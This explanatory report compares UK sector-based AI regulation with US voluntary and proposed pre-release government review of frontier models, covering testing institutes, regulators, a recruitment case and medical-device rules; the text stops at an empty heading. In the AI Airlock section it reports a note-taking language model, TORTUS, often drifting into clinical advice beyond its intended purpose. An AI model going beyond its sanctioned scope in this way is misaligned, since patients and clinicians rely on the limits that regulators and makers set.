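# UK sector-based AI regulation and US proposals for government review of frontier models before release

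## What governments can check, and when

In a pre-release review, a government examines an AI model, or has it examined, before the developer makes it available to customers or the public. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal review, and bills in Congress would make review compulsory. The United Kingdom has no general AI law and no single AI authority. Its sector-based policy, which ministers set out in a 2023 white paper, leaves AI to the regulators that already oversee medicines, finance, communications and personal data. A government institute tests the most capable models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

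Officials in the UK and the US both regulate AI products and inspect models, so it is too simple to say that the UK does the first and the US does the second.

### From training to product

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many jobs, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a chemistry question. Because the technology keeps improving, a model can be at the frontier in spring and behind it by winter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are sometimes called "frontier labs" because they build the most advanced systems, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a more precise definition, which is hard to write. The June 2026 order left officials to define "covered frontier model" later, as the Congressional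 Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

A developer first trains a model by running very large quantities of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, known as weights, until the output is useful. Further training shapes how the model responds to instructions and which requests it refuses. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

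Next, the developer's own staff use the model internally, writing code with it, running experiments and looking for faults. A review tied to the release date may therefore begin after the model has been in use for some time. During that period, a model with access to the company's systems or the internet can already do damage.

Release is when the developer makes the model available to customers or the public, and it often happens in steps. A small group of outside organisations may get the model first. Some models stop at that step, at least for a while. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Anthropic called its own model Mythos too dangerous for public release.

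What a government can do after a model is released depends on how the developer released it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A government can still order a developer to shut off access to a closed model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Ordering Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2 would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

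Finally, other companies, usually called deployers, build the model into their products. A hospital supplier, a bank or a social network pays for access (or downloads an open model), adds its own data and instructions, and sells the result under its own name. One model may be used in thousands of products, most of which its developer has never seen.

This last step also makes it less clear who is responsible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and they are not in the best position to spot a risk or prevent the harm. A regulator that deals only with the deployer may therefore be unable to get a fault fixed.

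### The model or the use, before or after

Most of the measures that governments have tried differ in whether officials check the model itself or a particular use of it, and in whether they check before or after release.

Checking the model means finding out what it can do, whoever uses it. The main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, which the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale keeps the questions private because models score misleadingly well on tests that circulate widely. The company tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about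 half the time, with the best reaching roughly 67%. Models that flagged a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

The way a model answers dangerous questions in a test carries over into every product built on it, unless the deployer adds a filter. The test cannot establish how much harm those answers will cause, because the same question can come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and the test does not measure how many of each will ask it.

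Checking a use means asking whether a product does its particular job safely and lawfully, for example whether diagnostic software misses tumours or whether a lender's system treats applicants of different races differently. A model that is good enough for one job can be hopeless at another. Sector regulators, the public bodies with legal powers over one industry or subject, know what goes wrong in their own fields and can punish it. They are less equipped to deal with dangers that affect every industry at once, such as those from a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

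Checking a model before release lets officials find faults before they hurt customers, while the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. For open-weight models, it is the only chance to keep a faulty model out of circulation. But early reviewers work quickly and have to guess at uses that nobody has tried. Later reviewers can draw on complaints, error rates and incidents, though some of those incidents will have injured people.

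For a check on a particular use of AI, timing depends on when the product is released. A company might build a medical tool on a model that has been public for a year, but a regulator can still examine the tool before it goes on sale and reaches patients.

The two questions give four combinations, and both countries have something in each.

| | The model itself | A particular use |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | UK: the AI Security Institute tests new models by agreement with developers. US: federal agencies review new models under the voluntary scheme of June 2026. | UK: medical software has to meet safety requirements before sale. US: the Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI medical devices before sale. |
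| After release | UK: the AI Security Institute has tested open-weight models, GLM-5.2 among them. US: the Commerce Department's testing centre has assessed GLM-5.2. | UK: regulators responded to Grok, a chatbot already in public use. US: the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive products. |

Tests of models after release get less attention than the others, but they help show how much a pre-release review can achieve. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, officials who find a worrying hacking ability in a closed model and persuade its developer to restrict it may have about half a year before an open model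 with a similar ability is free to download.

Checks before and after release are also less separate in practice than in the table. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover both testing before release and assessment after it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also covered both. Checking at both stages is sensible because developers keep changing their models after release, and a test result applies only to the version that officials tested.

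Checks on uses have legal force in both countries, and a company that ignores them risks a penalty or a ban on sales, but governments need the developer's consent to test a model before release. Officials can test open-weight models without consent because anyone can download them. The suspension that the US administration imposed on Anthropic is an exception, because the administration used compulsion against a model rather than a product.

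### Access, assessment and approval

"Review" can mean three different things, and much of the debate about it is confused because each side has a different meaning in mind.

- Access: officials may test the model. A customs officer may open a traveller's suitcase, but need not, and most suitcases go through unopened.
- Assessment: officials must reach a finding on the model. A food hygiene inspector has to give a restaurant a score, though a restaurant with a poor score can usually stay open.
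- Approval: the developer may not release the model without the officials' consent. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has licensed it.

The three arrangements have different results if officials are short of staff and do nothing. Under access, the release goes ahead, and nobody outside need know that no test took place. Under assessment, the release may still go ahead, but the officials have failed in a duty, and a legislature or a court can ask them why. Under approval, the release cannot go ahead. Approval is therefore the only one of the three that can keep a dangerous model off the market by itself, and the only one that lets a slow agency hold up a harmless model indefinitely. Supporters of approval tend to focus on the risk from dangerous models, while opponents tend to focus on delays to harmless ones.

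Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute relies on developers' goodwill and has no legal power to make them share a model, which only legislation could change. The US order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also offers federal agencies access by agreement, and its text rules out reading it as authority for a compulsory licence.

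Neither country has a general requirement that frontier models be approved before release. A medicines regulator can refuse to approve an unsafe drug, but the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had to ask developers to hold back unsafe systems in October 2026: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

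### Who the bodies are

Both governments reorganised in the second half of 2026, and documents only a few months old can carry names that are now out of date. In Britain the change came on 22 July, when the government set out its plans in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. It broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had led on AI, and shared out its work among other departments. The British bodies that matter most for AI are these:

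- The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates frontier models and researches their risks. It is part of the government and has no regulatory powers. It dates from November 2023 and belonged to DSIT until the July changes moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.
- Ofcom regulates communications, which covers broadcasting, phone and broadband networks, and the safety of online services. It is independent of ministers. Policy in its field now belongs to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.
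- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the law on personal data, also independently. It is turning into a body called the Information Commission.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. It is independent too, and answers to the Treasury and Parliament.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law. It is a government department without a minister at its head. The ministry that oversees its field took the name Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July.
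- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a device. It is an agency of the Department of Health and Social Care.

The ICO is changing its structure as well as its name. Until now, the law has given the regulator's powers to one person, the Information Commissioner. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* transfers those powers to a board with a chair and a chief executive, as the minister Lord Leong explained to the House of Lords in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026). The regulator was still using its old name in June 2026, in the ICO's *One year on* (2026).

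None of these six bodies directs the others. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators are responsible for some of the harms AI can cause, but no single body co-ordinates them, so some people who are harmed have nowhere to complain. The July changes created an AI Taskforce close to the Prime Minister, but it works on government strategy and does not regulate anyone.

On the American side there are fewer bodies to keep track of:

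- The Department of Commerce deals with trade, technical standards and export controls. Inside it is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and inside NIST is the centre that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. It belongs to no department. It has no special powers over AI, and relies on a general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.
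- Congress makes federal law. It could turn voluntary review into a legal duty, and it could also pre-empt state laws on AI, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same subject.

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By late October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Agreements and assessments from before that autumn use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

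The centre has duties much like AISI's, but also a commercial and diplomatic brief. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They are also the industry's main federal contact for testing, assess rival countries' AI systems, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

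## The 2023 white paper: AI given to existing UK regulators

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out its plan for sector-based regulation. Under the plan, existing regulators such as the ICO and the FCA apply five common principles to AI in their own fields. They received no new powers to do this. Labour prime ministers Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have since kept the arrangement.

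Ministers were responding partly to complaints from businesses, which were more about confusing regulation than about danger. As an illustration, ministers described a fictional insurer that wants to use AI to set premiums. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law might all apply, and the company delays its launch because it cannot work out what these laws together require.

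The white paper describes AI by two features that cause trouble for regulators, and gives no strict legal definition. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they learn patterns from data in ways their programmers may not have foreseen, which makes their decisions hard to explain. Some are also autonomous, meaning they can act without a person's continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. Regulators can work out narrower definitions for their own industries.

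### Five principles, no new powers

The principles apply to every industry:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the organisations responsible should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its decisions.
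- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair results in a market.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

Each regulator decides what the principles mean in its field and which to put first when two conflict. For example, checking a lender's algorithm for racial bias may require highly sensitive data on customers' race.

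The principles do not have the force of law. A regulator can apply them only through its existing powers, and ministers acknowledged in a footnote that a regulator that exceeded them could face a legal challenge. Under the fifth principle, people should be able to contest harmful decisions, but the UK government said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress.

Ministers said they were not legislating because new legal requirements could hold back companies developing or adopting AI, and because a statute would be slow to change as the technology changed. They preferred to let regulators try the principles first and learn from the results. Most of industry agreed, but some regulators worried that they had no legal basis for considering the principles.

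To address that worry, ministers expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to show that they had taken the principles into account, but could still conclude that their industry needed no action. The government said it would drop the duty if monitoring showed that the principles worked without it. No government has yet brought the duty before Parliament.

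The white paper also gave central government several support tasks, because no single regulator can see the whole economy. Officials would keep a register of AI risks, watch for new developments and check whether the principles were working. They would also look for risks that no regulator covered, though closing such a gap might take a change in the law. Their other tasks were to advise regulators and the public, keep British rules compatible with those abroad, and support a "sandbox", in which regulators help companies bring new products to market.

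### Why ministers chose to regulate uses

The main argument for regulating uses is that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that handles complaints for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. Risk also varies within an industry. AI used to detect superficial scratches on power station machinery is fairly low-risk, so it would make little sense to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk.

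Ministers added that a regulator should consider the harm of not using AI, such as an illness that doctors miss without it. A regulator that already knows the industry can better weigh that harm against the risk of using AI. The UK government also expected a new regulator for all AI to add "complexity and confusion" and to conflict with existing regulators.

These arguments work well for the scratch detector, whose risks depend almost entirely on where a company installs it. They work less well for a general-purpose model, as ministers recognised in 2023 when they wrote that a defect in such a model could quickly affect every product adapted from it. They also wrote that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit.

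The white paper still considered it too early to act. It suggested that government might one day monitor how much computing power developers used to train their models, perhaps with a legal duty to report the largest models. It also left liability law unchanged, out of concern that too much liability for businesses using AI would discourage them from adopting it, and that too much for developers would hamper innovation.

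### The bill that never came

In February 2024 the same ministers published the UK government's response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It included £10 million to help regulators build their skills and tools. Ministers also asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, covering the risks in their field, what they were doing about them, whether they had the right staff, and what they would do over the next year.

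The government had changed its position on the most capable models considerably in eleven months. It now accepted that regulating by use could "miss significant risks posed by highly capable general-purpose systems". These systems presented some of the greatest potential risks, but existing regulation covered them least and their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. Ministers also doubted that companies would keep voluntary promises while competing to release ever more capable models.

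The government proposed that any binding rules should apply only to the few companies developing the most powerful models. Whether a model was covered would depend on the computing power used to train it and its results in tests of risky abilities, and officials would adjust the thresholds as the technology improved. But the government set several conditions for legislating, which would make it easy to justify waiting. It would have to lack confidence that all developers would carry out voluntary measures effectively, find that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and be confident that new rules would reduce those risks without unduly harming innovation or competition.

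Labour won the general election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, the new government promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the accompanying briefing paper gave no details of the widely expected AI bill.

The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year so that they could write a broader one that also covered copyright. The narrower version had already drawn criticism. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness to an inquiry recalls the government describing its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and objects that such a bill would do little about systems like ChatGPT.

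The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Ministers put AI measures into other bills instead. According to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026), a police bill would create a legal framework for facial recognition, and a Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions. Like the white paper, both bills deal with particular uses, and neither contains the requirements on developers that Labour had promised.

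Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that no one should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop". Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) interpreted this as leaving room for new rules on frontier developers. The spokesperson did not announce a bill or a date.

A few weeks later Narayan, the AI minister, sounded much less interested in a new law. Campaigners wanted one on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan replied that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal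 to train a frontier model there.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

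By December the government was defending the sector-based approach on different grounds. In 2023 ministers had said that the risk depended on how AI was used. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid rules that make them harder to get. His argument concerns Britain's bargaining position, so it would hold even if the risk came from the model itself.

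### A tool that screens job applicants

Recruitment is a good test of the system because it happens in every industry. The UK government used it in 2024 to illustrate the problem of liability. In its fictional example, an accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies buys a tool that shortlists candidates from their application forms. A British company, Quantum Talent Technologies, built the tool on a foreign developer's general-purpose model, which learned from biased records of past hiring. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith.

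Ms Smith's most direct remedy is against the accountancy firm. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers from discriminating in recruitment on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. It also covers indirect discrimination, in which an employer applies a rule to everyone that puts one group at a disadvantage and that the employer cannot justify. She can take her claim to an employment tribunal, which can award compensation.

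A rejected job applicant has to bring the case herself, and she may not know that software rejected her. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware when an organisation uses AI in a way that affects their rights. Even if she knows, she cannot tell from her own rejection how the tool treated other applicants. To show a pattern, she would need the results for many people, which the employer and the software company hold.

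Two regulators can act without waiting for her to sue:

- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act. It can investigate an employer, order it to put an unlawful practice right, and support an individual's case. It cannot impose a fine.
- The ICO can act if an organisation uses applicants' personal data unfairly. It can demand information, order changes and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

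The ICO can also deal with Quantum, because the software company handles applicants' data. In audits of real companies of this kind, published in November 2024, the ICO found that some recruitment tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. The companies had agreed to the audits, and the tools were already on the market.

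Data protection law has extra safeguards for important decisions that a computer makes alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make such decisions in more circumstances than before, but they must tell the person, listen to any objections, and offer a human review and a way to contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a manager at Count Your Pennies gives each application meaningful consideration before rejecting it. Only clicking "confirm" probably does not count as meaningful consideration, but an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the manager did more than that.

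Other regulators can do less. In 2023 ministers expected the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which has since become part of the Fair Work Agency, to help the ICO and the EHRC write joint guidance on recruitment tools. But the inspectorate's rules apply to recruitment agencies, and Count Your Pennies is hiring for itself. The CMA's consumer powers do not apply, because an accountancy firm buying office software is not a consumer. The government published guidance, *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, in March 2024, but employers do not have to follow it.

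No regulator clearly has the power to make the foreign developer fix its model. The developer did not employ Ms Smith, sell anything to her or decide on her application. The UK government acknowledged that it is difficult under equality law to hold anyone liable except the organisation that uses the tool, although its supplier may also be liable in limited circumstances. The ICO might investigate whether the developer lawfully used British people's data in training, but that is separate from whether the model is biased against some of them when they apply for jobs.

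Count Your Pennies could therefore pay compensation and stop using the tool while other employers carry on with it.

### What the critics found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, made a broader version of this point in *Regulating AI in the UK*, published four months after the white paper. It found that large parts of the economy had no regulator, or only partial regulation, and that it was unclear who would apply the principles there. For example, no regulator monitors recruitment comprehensively, even in industries that otherwise have a strong regulator. The institute also pointed to policing and education, where a patchwork of bodies shares oversight, and to government departments' own use of AI in areas such as benefits.

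The white paper gives an example from legal services. Regulators in England and Wales oversee only six kinds of legal work. The UK government noted that an AI service that writes wills or contracts could fall outside all six, though most customers would assume it was regulated.

Self-driving cars presented a similar difficulty because road safety law relied on licensing human drivers. Parliament dealt with that in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The sector-based approach can therefore close a gap once someone has found it, but Parliament may have to pass a new law each time.

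Regulators' powers also vary widely. A company that breaks data protection law risks a fine of millions of pounds, but the EHRC cannot fine a company for discrimination. The five principles do not remove these differences, because each regulator has to apply them with the powers it has. Two companies that ignore the fairness principle in the same way could face very different consequences, depending on which law they broke.

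Staffing is another common criticism. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee found that several regulators, including Ofcom and the CMA, had no dedicated AI governance staff, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*. That finding makes the problem look worse than it was, because staff can work on AI as part of another job. The CMA, for example, had published a review of general-purpose models only months before.

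The £10 million was still small relative to the problem. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for an AI law, counts thirteen regulators that the government asked for AI plans. An equal split would give each less than £800,000. Some of these regulators were already struggling to hire AI specialists, who are scarce and in demand elsewhere. Holmes concludes in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that many regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all".

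The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that the law does not target the companies that create the systems. Its examples of harm included employers using AI to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator.

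In November another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the rules for advanced AI, including the lack of a legal power to access models (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

The complaints about weak regulators and unregulated developers need different remedies. More money would let the ICO audit more recruitment tools, but it would not give the ICO or anyone else authority over how a developer trains a general-purpose model.

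### The Financial Conduct Authority's approach

The sector-based approach ought to work best in finance, because the FCA has strong powers, a large staff and long experience of complicated products. It has said it does not plan extra rules for AI, and it relies mainly on two existing sets of rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business, so a bank cannot simply blame an algorithm for a bad lending decision.

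The FCA also helps firms try out new technology. By 2023 more than 800 businesses had used its sandbox, which got products to market about 40% faster on average, according to an estimate quoted in the white paper. The FCA has since added AI Live Testing, in which firms use AI with real customers while FCA staff advise them. The scheme tests how a firm uses AI, and the developer of the underlying model need not take part.

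In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that more than three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI. It criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Its concerns included credit decisions that customers cannot understand, insurance that becomes too expensive for vulnerable people, and trading systems that all react in the same way during a crisis. Much of this evidence concerned potential harms, and the committee did not estimate the losses customers had already suffered.

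The FCA argues that rules about outcomes apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision, while detailed rules about AI would soon be out of date. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and which executives would be accountable when AI causes harm, but it did not ask for an AI law for finance. They disagree mostly about how much a firm should have to work out for itself. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret the Consumer Duty, but a small lender may decide that it is safer not to use AI. The white paper was meant to reduce this kind of hesitation.

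Financial regulators can also set requirements for the services that some technology suppliers provide to financial firms. The Treasury must first designate the supplier as a "critical third party", which it can do if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. When the committee reported, the regime had been in force for a year and the Treasury had not designated any companies. The committee urged it to start with the main AI and cloud providers. Even if it did, the powers would cover only the resilience of services to financial firms, not a model's effects on the rest of the economy.

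### How regulators answer the charge of fragmentation

Regulators accept part of the criticism. Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC gave evidence to the human rights committee in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, the hearing included calls for more money and closer cooperation, and regulators warned that legal powers alone would not deal with the harms.

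The regulators cooperate mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up in 2020 and the FCA later joined. Its members watch for new technologies together and have published joint papers on the benefits and harms of algorithms. In 2024 the forum opened a trial service, the AI and Digital Hub, where a company could put one question about a new product to all four regulators and get a single answer. The white paper's hypothetical insurer, struggling with both data protection law and financial regulation, could have used this service.

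The hub would have done less for Ms Smith because it advised companies before they launched a product and did not take complaints from people affected afterwards. The forum cannot give its members new powers, and the UK government recognised in 2023 that the forum had not been set up to run the whole AI framework. The EHRC, which enforces the law that the recruitment tool most obviously breaks, is not one of the forum's four members.

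## Medical AI: a UK regulator that requires checks before sale

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in Britain must first have evidence that the software is safe and works as intended. For riskier products, an outside body must also certify the software before sale. The sector-based approach therefore includes approval before sale, the strongest form of review, but only for finished medical products. The developer of a frontier model used in such a product does not need approval to release the model.

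### When software counts as a medical device

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The manufacturer must state the product's intended purpose. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), that statement determines whether the product is a medical device, which risk class it belongs to and what evidence it needs.

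Two similar products can therefore face very different rules. The MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, recently issued guidance on software that listens to a consultation. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, from the health technology news site HTN, reports that some tools are not medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A tool that listens to the same conversation and warns the doctor of possible sepsis would probably be a medical device.

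Devices fall into Class I, IIa, IIb or III, from the lowest risk to the highest. The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I device declares that the device meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. For Class IIa and above, an Approved Body must assess the evidence and issue a certificate. Approved Bodies are independent organisations that the MHRA designates and supervises, and manufacturers pay them. The MHRA licenses medicines itself, but it does not normally examine a device before sale.

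The class of diagnostic software often depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis", which would put it in Class IIa or higher. The MHRA found persistent uncertainty about what this term means for software that writes in ordinary language. Telling a woman that she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia is more clearly a diagnosis than telling her that her haemoglobin is low, but she might respond to both in the same way.

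The manufacturer has to show, with documentation, how the product meets the safety requirements for its intended use. The MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* confirms that these requirements cover bias and poor performance on new groups of patients.

Some of the checking happens abroad. Great Britain still accepts many devices with a CE mark, which indicates conformity with European Union rules, and a European body will have assessed the riskier ones. Ministers consulted in early 2026 on accepting the mark indefinitely, according to the UK government's *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026).

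Manufacturers also have duties after sale. The trade guide *UK Medical Device Regulation Post-Brexit* explains that since June 2025 they have had to follow a monitoring plan, write periodic reports and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These rules work best when something identifiable goes wrong. Software that slowly becomes less accurate for one group of patients may never cause an incident that anyone recognises.

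Class I is the weakest part of the system. Experts advising the MHRA pointed out that nobody verifies a Class I device's intended purpose when it enters the market. A company can therefore avoid an outside check by describing its product modestly enough.

### What the AI Airlock tested

In April 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which it works with developers to find out where the device rules work poorly for AI. A pilot with four case studies ran until March 2025. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase, which ran for the following year.

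| Product | What it does | What the MHRA wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from medical consultations | When note-taking becomes clinical advice |
| Nu and Aegis | Talk to and monitor people trying to lose weight | When a wellness product becomes a medical device |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital stays when patients go home | How to monitor a tool and plan changes to it |
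| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye diseases | How to monitor a tool for rare diseases, with few patients |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How to spot worse performance on some skin tones |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | How to measure accuracy when laboratories differ |
| Octopath | Looks for signs of cancer in tissue slides | How to evaluate and update many kinds of algorithm |

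Three of the products, TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler, were tested in more than one environment. For the other four, experts worked through regulatory problems in simulation workshops. The MHRA helped frame the questions, but the participants ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The results are best treated as evidence of where the rules are unclear, not as independent proof that any product is safe.

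Without active safeguards, about 39% of TORTUS's notes from real consultations showed signs of going beyond the product's intended purpose, compared with 20% with safeguards. Its maker had not decided to turn a note-taker into a diagnostic tool, but the language model sometimes behaved like one, and a disclaimer would not have prevented this.

TORTUS also showed the limits of testing before sale. One safeguard, designed to stop users from manipulating the software, worked well in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real consultations, because the doctors were not trying to manipulate it. Another, which removed invented content, worked in both settings.

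A second problem is that people may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use, so almost everything it produced was correct. Workshop participants expected doctors to read such notes less carefully over time and so miss the remaining errors. Many manufacturers count a doctor's review as a safety measure, and the MHRA concluded that they should monitor whether it still works.

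For some products, it was unclear what counted as a right answer. Octopath reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If so, a test that treats the pathologists' count as correct would wrongly score those cells as errors by the software.

An independent evaluation found that participants liked the programme but wanted it to lead to clearer guidance.

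### The National Commission and the position in late 2026

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Two NHS doctors led it, and it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN reports that 73% of respondents in the commission's research disagreed that the existing framework was enough to ensure safety and performance.

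The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It concluded that a single check before sale suits products that stay the same, while AI products change and perform differently from one hospital to another. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main proposals:

- New AI models for healthcare would start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and earn fuller authorisation through their results with patients.
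- Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use.
- The public could look up safety information about a particular device, including incidents.
- The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

HTN adds that those powers could include fines, and that the commission wants to require more than self-registration for some software that companies now place in Class I.

The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). But it has changed little so far. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which software counts as a device and which class it belongs in. The government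 committed only to exploring the L-plate idea. A third phase of the Airlock, funded for three years, will test ways of monitoring devices after sale.

Draft regulations from 2026 would let a manufacturer agree certain software updates in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *UK medical devices reform*. The draft also has more detailed risk classes that explicitly cover software, though the law firm Hill Dickinson notes in *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* that some critics think the draft handles software badly. In September, ministers proposed amendments to a separate Health Bill that would support a future licensing regime for devices (Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026)).

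### When the model inside a product changes

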